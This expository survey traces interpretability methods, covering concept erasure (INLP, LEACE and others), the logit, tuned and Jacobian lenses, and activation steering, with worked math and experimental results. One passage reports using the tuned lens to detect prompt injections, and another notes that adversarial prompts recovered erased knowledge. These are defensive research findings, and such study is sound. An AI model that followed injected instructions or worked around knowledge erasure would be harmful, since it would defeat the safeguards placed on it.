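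They also tested the method on 393,423 short biographies from the web, using activations from BERT, a language model released in 2018, to predict each person's profession. For each profession, they measured how much more often the profession classifier correctly identified members of one gender than the other. Applying the method with 300 classifiers reduced the typical gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy on professions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

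*Null It Out* came out in April 2020, a month after the first Circuits post. It named two predecessors, Bolukbasi's projection and adversarial training, in which a network learns a task while an opponent tries to extract the protected information from it. Ravfogel and colleagues also noted that their method, INLP, resembles partial least squares, a regression method that was the subject of a tutorial in a chemistry journal in 1986. Partial least squares keeps the directions that vary most with the variable being predicted, while INLP removes similar directions.

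In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Goldberg used INLP for causal analysis instead of fairness, without changing its mathematics. They were answering the objection that a network may not use what a probe can read. *LEACE* describes their method, amnesic probing, as deleting a property from one layer's activations, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring how much worse its predictions get. The method also deletes random directions for comparison. They found that a probe's accuracy was generally a poor guide to how much the model relied on a property.

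### Four ways to delete less

INLP often needs dozens of rounds, and each round removes information that the model may need for other purposes. By 2022 several groups were looking for a method that changed the representations less.

Ravfogel, Michael Twiton, Goldberg and Ryan Cotterell set the problem up as a game in R-LACE, a method from 2022. One player chooses a projection $P$ that may delete at most $k$ directions, and the other then trains the best linear predictor $\theta$ it can on the projected vectors:

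$$\max_P \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta \cdot Px,\ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the predictor's loss. Ravfogel's team solved some cases exactly and used gradient descent for the rest.

Shun Shao, Yftah Ziser and Shay Cohen developed spectral attribute removal (SAL), which works directly from the cross-covariance between activations and labels. The cross-covariance measures how each coordinate of the activation varies with each label, and SAL deletes the directions in which it is strongest. Matthäus Kleindessner and colleagues developed a related method by adapting principal component analysis to fairness.

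Pantea Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed the simplest version in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). They deleted one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. On the gender task from *Null It Out*, this single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and moved the remaining words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations between names and topics, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

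In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that their method blocks every linear classifier and that no smaller edit would do so. None of the earlier groups had proved either result for its own method.

### When a linear classifier can do no better than guess

Let $x$ be an activation and $z$ its label. A linear predictor predicts $z$ by computing $Ax + b$. Belrose and colleagues call $x$ linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The loss people normally use to train probes is convex. They proved that $x$ is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average activation.

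If every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor does better than a constant. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss from giving every member the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is $A$ times the class's average activation, plus $b$. This value is the same for every class, so predicting it for every input does at least as well as the original predictor.

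Now suppose that a constant guess is the best that any linear predictor can do. Then the first training step must have nowhere to go. In the tense example from the account of probes, that step depended on the average of $(p - y)h$, where $p$ was the predicted probability and $y$ the label. If $p$ is simply the frequency of the label, this average works out to

$$p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid y = 1]\big),$$

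which is zero only if the class has the same average activation as everything else.

Equal averages are the same thing as zero cross-covariance, because for any coordinate $i$ and class $j$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j) = P(z = j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid z = j] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

Let $\Sigma_{xz}$ be the table of these covariances. Editing $x$ to $Px + c$ changes the table to $P\Sigma_{xz}$, so the edit succeeds exactly when $P\Sigma_{xz} = 0$. Belrose and colleagues used this condition to show that SAL, Haghighatkhah's single projection and Kleindessner's method all block linear classifiers completely, given suitable settings.

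The guarantee covers convex losses, so a classifier may still beat chance by other measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that equal averages don't stop a linear score from ranking one class above the other. For example, if one class has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the other has 1, 1, 1 and −3, both average zero, but a cutoff at zero classifies six of the eight correctly.

### The smallest edit that works

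Many choices of $P$ satisfy $P\Sigma_{xz} = 0$, including $P = 0$, which deletes everything. LEACE uses the one that minimizes the expected squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert Px + c - x\rVert^2$.

The edited version of each coordinate $x_i$ has to be a linear function of $x$ that is uncorrelated with the label and as close to $x_i$ as possible. Finding it is a regression problem, in which we predict $x_i$ from the parts of $x$ that are uncorrelated with the label. Each coordinate is a separate regression, so the same edit is optimal however heavily our measure of the change weights one coordinate against another.

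Regression is easiest when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening achieves this by multiplying the centered activation by $W = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. In the whitened coordinates, the regression is an ordinary perpendicular projection. This gives the LEACE formula,

$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Pi$ projects onto the directions in $W\Sigma_{xz}$. Read from right to left, the formula whitens the activation, picks out the part that varies with the label, and unwhitens that part. What remains after subtracting it from $x$ is the edited activation. (If the activations don't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse stands in for the inverse.)

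Suppose an activation has two coordinates with covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and two equally common classes have average activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The classes differ on average only in the first coordinate, so any successful edit has to ignore $x_1$ and build its output from $x_2$. The obvious edit replaces $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(0, x_2)$. It changes the activation by $x_1^2$, which averages 2.

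But $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, so $x_2$ contains some information about $x_1$. The best linear guess at $x_1$ from $x_2$ has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)/\mathrm{Var}(x_2) = 1/2$. LEACE therefore replaces $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_2/2,\ x_2)$, and the expected squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - x_2/2)^2\big] = 2 - 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5.$$

Rebuilding $x_1$ this way doesn't bring the class back, because the average of $x_2$ is the same in both classes.

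The formula gives the same answer. For example, whitening moves the activation (3, 2) to about (1.94, 0.94), and moves the direction between the classes, (1, 0), to about (0.79, −0.21). The projection of the whitened activation onto the whitened direction is twice (0.79, −0.21). Undoing the whitening turns this projection into (2, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 2) leaves (1, 2), which is $(x_2/2, x_2)$.

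LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it does not move points at right angles to the subspace they land on. Ravfogel and colleagues had chosen perpendicular projections for INLP because these send each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But blocking a classifier determines only which directions the edit must remove, not where the points land, so one can choose a better subspace.

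INLP does badly on this example. A least-squares classifier would have weights along (2, −1), because it uses $x_2$ to cancel some of the noise in $x_1$. Deleting that direction leaves class averages of (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). These still differ, so a second round deletes the only direction left and sends every activation to (0, 0), for an expected squared change of 4. With hundreds of dimensions the loss is less drastic, but every round still removes a direction that may have little to do with the concept.

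An even smaller edit is possible if each activation's label is known at the time of the edit. EleutherAI, the open research group where LEACE originated, also derived this variant. The variant regresses the activations on the labels and keeps the residuals, the parts that the labels don't predict. In the example, it subtracts each class's average, which gives an expected squared change of 1. These labels are rarely available for a deployed model, so this version is mainly useful for analysis.

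The derivation uses Jensen's inequality, covariances and least-squares regression, but no results about circuits. The formula would work just as well on a spreadsheet of medical measurements, with the patient's sex as the concept to erase.

### What LEACE did to real models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography experiment with BERT. After LEACE deleted a single direction, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result, but INLP did not achieve it with a small edit. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs no gradient descent. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between the genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. So a classifier can still perform differently for men and women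 even after perfect linear erasure of gender.

Belrose et al. also reran amnesic probing on BERT, this time removing information about 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly readable, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect on the model's predictions at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. Someone using only INLP might have concluded that BERT relies on parts of speech mostly in its middle layers, when much of that effect could have come from deleting hundreds of unrelated dimensions.

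Because LEACE makes such small edits, they could apply it to every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Doing the same with INLP reduces the output to gibberish. Erasing a concept from one layer changes what the later layers receive, so they fitted the edits in layer order, passing each layer's edited activations to the next. They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, including Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's own Pythia, and then measured each model's prediction loss on text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

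| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| (Guessing from token frequencies) | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the models depend heavily on parts of speech, and they take the larger damage from SAL as a sign that it destroys other useful information. The comparison with SAL is convincing. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because after LEACE both of the Pythia models in the table did worse than a model that ignores context. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs shouldn't do that much damage, so some of it probably came from pushing activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. The random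 edits don't rule this out, since a random direction is unlikely to matter much to the model. Belrose and colleagues wrote that concept scrubbing needed much more validation, starting with narrower concepts.

### Who made LEACE, and why

The LEACE paper lists EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as affiliations. Nora Belrose and Stella Biderman were at EleutherAI, and Belrose was also first author on the tuned lens, a trained variant of the logit lens. Ravfogel, who had led INLP and R-LACE and worked on amnesic probing, was a co-author, as was Cotterell from the R-LACE team. LEACE therefore continued Ravfogel and Cotterell's earlier work on erasure, with new collaborators.

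The LEACE paper gives two motives for erasing a concept, both from earlier erasure papers. One is fairness, since a classifier cannot use gender or race if the information is gone. The other is interpretability, as in amnesic probing, which removes a concept to see how the model's behavior changes.

EleutherAI's interest in AI safety may have supplied a third. In spring 2023, a few months before LEACE appeared, an EleutherAI team tried to improve an unsupervised method for finding out whether a language model believes a statement. The method compares a model's activations on a statement and its negation. The team used LEACE to erase any linear information about whether an activation came from the statement or its negation, and about which paraphrase of the statement the model had read. They considered the project largely unsuccessful. EleutherAI describes this as a use of LEACE, not as the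 reason for inventing it, but the timing makes a connection plausible. The project was top-down representation work, whether or not it prompted LEACE.

In the introduction of the LEACE paper, Belrose and colleagues draw on the reverse-engineering program to justify using a linear method on a deep network. Their evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces comes from Elhage's 2021 framework for transformer circuits, Nanda's Othello post, published three months earlier, and a 2023 study of causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca. These sources may have given them more confidence that scrubbing every layer would work. The idea of linear edits to hidden layers was older, since Elazar's team had already made such edits to BERT in 2021.

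### How close the rivals were

In December 2022, six months before LEACE, Haghighatkhah's group already had a method that deleted the right direction. For a concept with two classes, it guards against linear classifiers as completely as LEACE does, and it changes the activations more only because its projection is orthogonal. It is the obvious edit in the worked example, where its expected change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. SAL amounts to the same projection in the two-class case. R-LACE also sought an orthogonal projection, and the solutions it found by gradient descent were very close to LEACE in practice.

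The agreement among these rivals is good evidence that the field did not need the reverse-engineering program to get this far. It is no evidence that erasure would have developed without Ravfogel's group, because the rivals had probably all read *Null It Out*. Somebody still had to prove that equal averages are necessary as well as sufficient, and to realize that the projection could be oblique. Neither step was trivial, because several groups had worked on the problem for years and assumed the projection had to be perpendicular. Still, Bashir Sadeghi and colleagues had studied erasure for linear regression without requiring a projection at all, in papers from 2019 and 2021. Once somebody wrote the problem as constrained least squares, the formula would have followed. Without LEACE, someone would likely have published it within a couple of years.

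Other researchers were working on nonlinear erasure. In May 2023, a month before LEACE, *Shielded Representations* used the gradients of a nonlinear classifier to move each activation to a point where that classifier could no longer tell the classes apart. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can block every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the activations, because a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

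### Erasure since LEACE

Much of the later work keeps the LEACE condition and adds requirements. SPLINCE satisfies the same condition while preserving the covariance between the activations and the main task's label, so that, for example, hiding gender does less harm to predictions of profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proves that LEACE and SPLINCE are special cases of a more general framework based on covariances. Other researchers try to make the whole distribution of activations independent of the concept, instead of only its average.

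Ravfogel's group pointed out in 2020 that gender may be impossible to predict across a whole set of biographies but still easy to predict among the nurses. They handled this by training each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses the same problem by instead imposing the constraint within each category of the main task, and uses LEACE as its main example of an eraser that ignores the categories.

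LEACE is also closely related to steering. For a concept with two classes, LEACE has to neutralize the difference between the class averages, which is the direction many people add to activations to steer a model. EleutherAI proved that moving an activation along this direction raises its score under any linear predictor that beats a constant guess. So a person can safely push that way to change a model's internal estimate of a concept without knowing exactly how the model reads it. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues proved in *MidSteer* (2026) that the standard way of steering a model away from unwanted behavior is a special case of LEACE.

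"Concept erasure" has also come to mean permanently removing knowledge from a model. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht et al., 2025) uses the model itself as a classifier to recognize text about an unwanted topic, then makes small updates to the model's weights so that it becomes less likely to write such text. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) aims to remove whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, and distinguishes this aim from the earlier work on bias. It uses a disentangler, a model that splits a network's internal vectors into interpretable features, to find the concept's features, then edits them out of the weights. *Robust Knowledge Erasure via Precise Editing of Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) extends the approach to token embeddings because people could often recover the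 erased knowledge with adversarial prompts or a little retraining.

A disentangler does much the same job as a sparse autoencoder, so it is fair to give the reverse-engineering program some credit for this newer kind of erasure. Without that program, this kind of erasure would need a different way of finding features. LEACE needs only labeled activations and their covariances.

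## The logit lens: a method found at least twice in 2020

Anyone with a copy of a language model can apply the logit lens, because it reuses a matrix that the model already contains. At least two parties found the method in 2020, apparently without knowing about each other. The name comes from *interpreting GPT*, which a writer using the pseudonym nostalgebraist posted on the forum LessWrong that summer.

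### Reading GPT-2 from the middle

GPT-2 1558M, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. Its output matrix is also its embedding table, with one row for each token. nostalgebraist thought of this table as a dictionary between tokens and activations. The dictionary works on the vectors that enter and leave the network, so he tried it on the vectors in between.

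For the activation $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, he computed

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell),$$

where norm shifts the 1,600 numbers so that they average zero and rescales them to a fixed length. The method involves no training.

He tried it on the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the earlier layers favored "oreceptor", and later ones switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the text continues with "billion". So the lens shows how the model arrives at its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

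The scores almost never resembled the input. After a single layer, they were already closer to the final output than to the token the model had just read. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that GPT-2 throws the input away immediately. Two readers suggested measuring the difference from the input instead of from the output, and the jump away from the input was then much smaller. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a list of 50,000.

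In another test, the text began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", then continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist found this odd, because a rule as simple as "if the text is repeating, keep repeating it" would have been enough. He guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can copy them, but he could not say how the copying worked. In 2021, more than a year later, Elhage's team described induction heads, which do this kind of copying.

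### Why the middle layers make sense at all

Mathematics doesn't guarantee that the lens works. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes. The activations would keep all their information, but the output table would turn them into nonsense.

He gave two reasons why training does not produce such a network. First, each layer adds its result to the stream, so activations keep the same coordinates unless something pushes them to change. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. For a total change of 1, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$ if a single layer makes the whole change, but only $48 \times (1/48)^2 = 1/48$ if 48 layers each make an equal share. Training therefore favors many small steps, and the intermediate activations come to resemble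 rough drafts of the final one.

This explanation predicts a gradual change from input to output, but he acknowledged that he did not see one. One reader sensibly replied that the embedding already predicts the next word, but from only one word, and that the first layer adds the context of all the words before it. On that view, the first jump should be large.

### The same idea in BERT

In January 2020, two months before the first Circuits post, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported the same operation on a different model. During training, BERT learns to fill in words hidden from a sentence, using the words on both sides. Its output layer, a small classifier, receives only the final layer's activations during this training. Kao's group, at National Taiwan University, also fed it the activations of each earlier layer, using sentences with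 no hidden words and without further training.

For most of the BERT-type models they tried, the output layer recovered more than 80% of the input tokens from the intermediate layers, though BERT-large did worse. From layer 3, it decoded "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" as "it was s a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements".

Kao's group presented the method as a way to probe a network without training a probe, and cited Hewitt and Liang on how hard it is to separate what a probe has learned from what the network represents. They also wanted to use it to improve models. They reasoned that if one output layer could decode nearly every layer, neighboring layers must be similar enough to duplicate. For example, they copied the first three layers of a 12-layer BERT to make a 15-layer one, then trained the larger model on specific tasks. Copying layers improved scores by about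 one point on a question-answering test and 0.6 points on a test of logical inference, but hardly at all on classifying movie reviews.

BERT's middle layers decoded into the input and GPT-2's into guesses at the next token, mostly because the two models learn to output different things. BERT learns to output the word at each position, so when no words are hidden, the correct output is the input. GPT-2 learns to output the next token. In both models, the middle layers decoded into something close to the final output, even though the output layer was never applied to them during training.

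nostalgebraist wrote that he had not seen his observation made elsewhere. A reader later found Kao's paper, judged that it "invents essentially the same technique", and asked people to cite both. We have only nostalgebraist's word that he did not know of the paper, but his different model, purpose and explanation all fit with it.

### What nostalgebraist was drawing on

Going by the dates, the Circuits thread could have influenced nostalgebraist but not Kao's group. Nostalgebraist used the GPT-3 abstract, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and another LessWrong post had linked to his by 12 September, so he wrote several months after the thread opened. However, he cites nothing from the thread. He contrasts the lens with research on which tokens a model attends to, and compares his picture of GPT-2 to Universal Transformers, an earlier design that refines a guess step by step.

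In the comments, a reader suggested a method that OpenAI's Clarity team used to break activations into interpretable parts. The team was Chris Olah's group, which was producing the Circuits thread. A reply, apparently from nostalgebraist, said that he needed a way to find very large sets of nearly perpendicular directions and asked whether standard techniques existed, so he doesn't seem to have been building on the team's work.

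He names no employer and mentions only "my work with GPT-2". He said he was interested in how GPT models work internally, and he also hoped the lens might lead to a better way of generating text. In the post he describes how a prediction changes with depth but doesn't try to work out which heads or neurons change it. By the definition used here, the post falls outside the reverse-engineering program, though his question about "plasma" comes close.

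People who wanted faster models had another reason to decode the middle layers. A network may reach the right answer to an easy example early, and early-exit methods such as DeeBERT (2020) and CALM (2022) save time by stopping there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) also describes Alain and Bengio's 2016 probes as early exits, because each one is a new output layer trained at some depth of an image network. It classes the logit lens as an early exit too, one that reuses the existing output layer. Researchers in both probing and efficiency were working close to this method, so it would probably have turned up within a year or two even if Kao's group and nostalgebraist had both missed it.

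### From layers to components

Later researchers applied the same matrix to smaller pieces of the network. The feed-forward block in each layer (the ordinary neurons, as opposed to the attention heads) adds $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the stream, where $m_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires and $v_i$ is that neuron's fixed vector. In 2022 Mor Geva and colleagues computed $W_U v_i$ to find which tokens each neuron makes more likely when it fires. This requires no input text because $v_i$ is part of the weights. Researchers have since used the same multiplication to label the features of sparse autoencoders and to check steering vectors.

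The December 2021 framework from Elhage's team supports a related method, direct logit attribution, which splits a token's score into one term per layer using the token's row of the output matrix. Nanda and colleagues split a probe's reading in Othello-GPT the same way, using the probe's weights instead.

Suppose, in a three-layer model, the embedding adds 2 to the score for "Obama" and the layers add −1, 3 and 4. The logit lens gives the running totals 2, 1, 4 and 8. Direct logit attribution gives the separate terms and can split them further. For example, the 3 from the second layer might consist of 3.5 from one attention head and −0.5 from the rest of the layer.

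nostalgebraist had already taken a step in this direction. In May 2021, seven months before the framework appeared, he released a notebook that looked at the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. But few people would want a separate number for every head unless they were trying to find out which heads do the work. So the program deserves credit for turning a general picture of the model's progress into a tool for locating components. Geva's method also depends on asking what individual neurons do, which puts it close to the program's aims.

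### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. He tried keeping the network's last layer in the calculation, but this only partly solved the problem. Belrose's team, mostly at EleutherAI, found that even with this fix the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token, which almost never happened in GPT-2.

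The lens was also biased. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities the lens assigned to tokens differed from those at the final layer by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues identified two causes. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, which amounts to assuming that they add nothing, but their average contribution may be far from zero. And the coordinates drift with depth, so the output layer may misread an early activation. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

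$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They start with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, and train it to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. This is a linear probe with the model's own output layer attached. For GPT-2 1558M, $A_\ell$ has 2.56 million weights, while learning a new output layer at each depth, as Alain and Bengio did, would take about 80 million per layer.

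The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on every family of models tested. To test whether it relied on the same information as the model, Nora Belrose and her colleagues searched for the directions that affected the lens most and deleted each one from the activations. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89).

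They also tried to detect prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, by looking for unusual sequences of predictions from layer to layer. The table gives results on Pythia 12B for some of the nine tasks and one of the two outlier detectors. A score of 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. The baseline measures how far a middle-layer activation lies from normal ones, without decoding it into tokens.

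| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (movie reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO (common sense about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens usually beats the logit lens, but it clearly beats the baseline on only one of the nine tasks, ARC-Challenge. Someone who only wanted to detect attacks could therefore do without either lens.

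The tuned lens does not depend on any result about circuits. Belrose's team builds on nostalgebraist's post and on Alain and Bengio's probes, and thanks nostalgebraist for discussions that led to the paper. Circuits research did influence how the team tested the lens. They cite Olah's 2020 work for the principle that researchers should check interpretations by intervening on the network, and they use a form of activation patching that Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022. Without those sources, they could have used amnesic probing, which they also cite. A group led by Alexander Yom Din proposed a similar lens at about the same time. Both groups came after the logit lens, so the similarity mainly suggests that the improvement was an obvious next step.

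### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the newest descendant of the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team has released its reverse-engineering work since 2021. They wanted to find the concepts a model could talk about, whether or not it was about to mention them.

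Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how a small change to an activation would affect the network's final activations. The Jacobian is the table of those effects, with one entry for every pair of an input coordinate and an output coordinate. Gurnee's team averages it over 1,000 passages of text and over the current and all later tokens in each passage. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, and the lens is

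$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the output layer takes the score for "red" from the first, and later layers always add the second to the first. Ignoring normalization, an activation of (0, 3) then scores 0 for "red" under the logit lens. Multiplying by the Jacobian accounts for the later addition and gives (3, 3), which scores 3.

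Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as a refinement of the logit lens and credit the tuned lens with the idea of a separate linear map for each layer. They compare the averaging to work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, who approximated how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. They cite Elhage's framework for the general strategy of treating a transformer as approximately linear.

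Gurnee's team compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, using questions with an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to think of Mars to reach the answer "red". As depth increased, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments in roughly the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up, and "Mars" was not among its top guesses. It is trained to match the final answer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the team considers a point in its favor. They concede that the logit lens finds much of the same content and is very useful in practice.

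They define the J-space as the set of activations that a small number of J-lens vectors (usually at most 25) can add up to. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but has an outsized effect on what the model reports. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, it chose soccer. After they replaced the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it said "Rugby". In a larger experiment, they split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the part outside. They compare the J-space to the global workspace described in a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

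Neel Nanda reviewed the research for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens firmly in the first group. It can show that "Mars" is in the model's activations, but reveals little about how it got there. He also explains part of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. By the time a model has processed "Michael Jordan", it has already looked up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens is built around the next word, while the J-lens also includes later words. The J-lens lost most of its measured advantage when Gurnee's team restricted it to a single token.

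Nanda and two junior researchers tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 passages to compute the Jacobian. They replicated the experiments on multilingual text and misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this may be because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results are weak evidence that Qwen was using the intermediate step.

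Computing the J-lens takes an output matrix, a gradient and an average, so nobody had to understand a circuit to build it. Other parts of the project did depend on the research program. Gurnee's team measured which attention heads copy J-space vectors between tokens and how widely the model's weights read them, and Nanda used earlier studies of factual-recall circuits to explain why the lens should work. The team that built the lens also exists to do this kind of research. Someone else could have improved the logit lens by averaging gradients, particularly after Hernandez's work, but would have had less reason to look for a shared workspace in the result.

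## Activation steering: what its inventors say they were trying to do

The formula for steering is a subtraction followed by an addition, so its derivation reveals little about where the idea came from. But the people who developed steering wrote down what they wanted it for, and most listed the work they thought they were building on.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, describe the simplest version, which they call Activation Addition, or ActAdd. The user picks two short prompts that differ in the property she cares about, such as "Love" and "Hate". She pads the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations that enter some layer. Then she runs the model on the text she wants it to continue. When the computation reaches the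 same layer, she makes the change

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-),$$

where $h$ is the activation for her text, $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the two prompts, and the coefficient $c$ sets the strength. The remaining layers run as usual, and nobody has to train anything.

Every token has its own activation, so the difference between two prompts is a short row of vectors, which ActAdd adds to the text's activations starting at the first token. Turner's group illustrates this by treating each activation as a single number. Suppose the activations for "I love dogs" at layer 6 are −10, 20, 35 and 5, where the first belongs to a marker that opens the text. The prompt "wedding" has −10 for the marker and 36 for the word, and a blank prompt has −10 and 4. The difference is 0 and 32, so with a coefficient of 1 the activations for "I love dogs" become −10, 52, 35 and 5. The marker's activation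 doesn't change because activations in GPT-2 depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so the marker has the same activation in every prompt. The activation for "I" now carries some information about weddings, which can affect later tokens.

One published example uses GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model on which nostalgebraist had tried the logit lens. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" at layer 24, and added ten times the difference to the model's activations for the text "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to". The model continued the text with the Place de la Concorde in Paris when unsteered and with the Vatican when steered.

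Slight variations on those two sentences worked much less well, and the team didn't know why. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model as insulting as before, and adding a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 made the text nearly incoherent.

Adding a wedding vector has a different effect from typing the word "weddings". Turner's group compared the two by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The vector reduced perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 times its normal value and barely changed it on other sentences (0.994). Typing "weddings" in front of every sentence helped nearly as much on wedding sentences (0.890) but made the others harder to predict (1.132). The group also took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" straight from the embedding table and added it at layer 20. The text hardly got angrier, so the layers between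 the embedding table and layer 20 must compute most of what makes the vector work.

### Smile vectors and probe gradients

Saphra and Wiegreffe see clear traces of Mikolov's word-vector arithmetic in steering vectors. Researchers who built image generators were the first to adopt this arithmetic. An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala averaged the latent vectors of a few pictures of smiling women, subtracted the average for women with neutral faces, and added the average for men with neutral faces, and the generator produced pictures of smiling men from the result.

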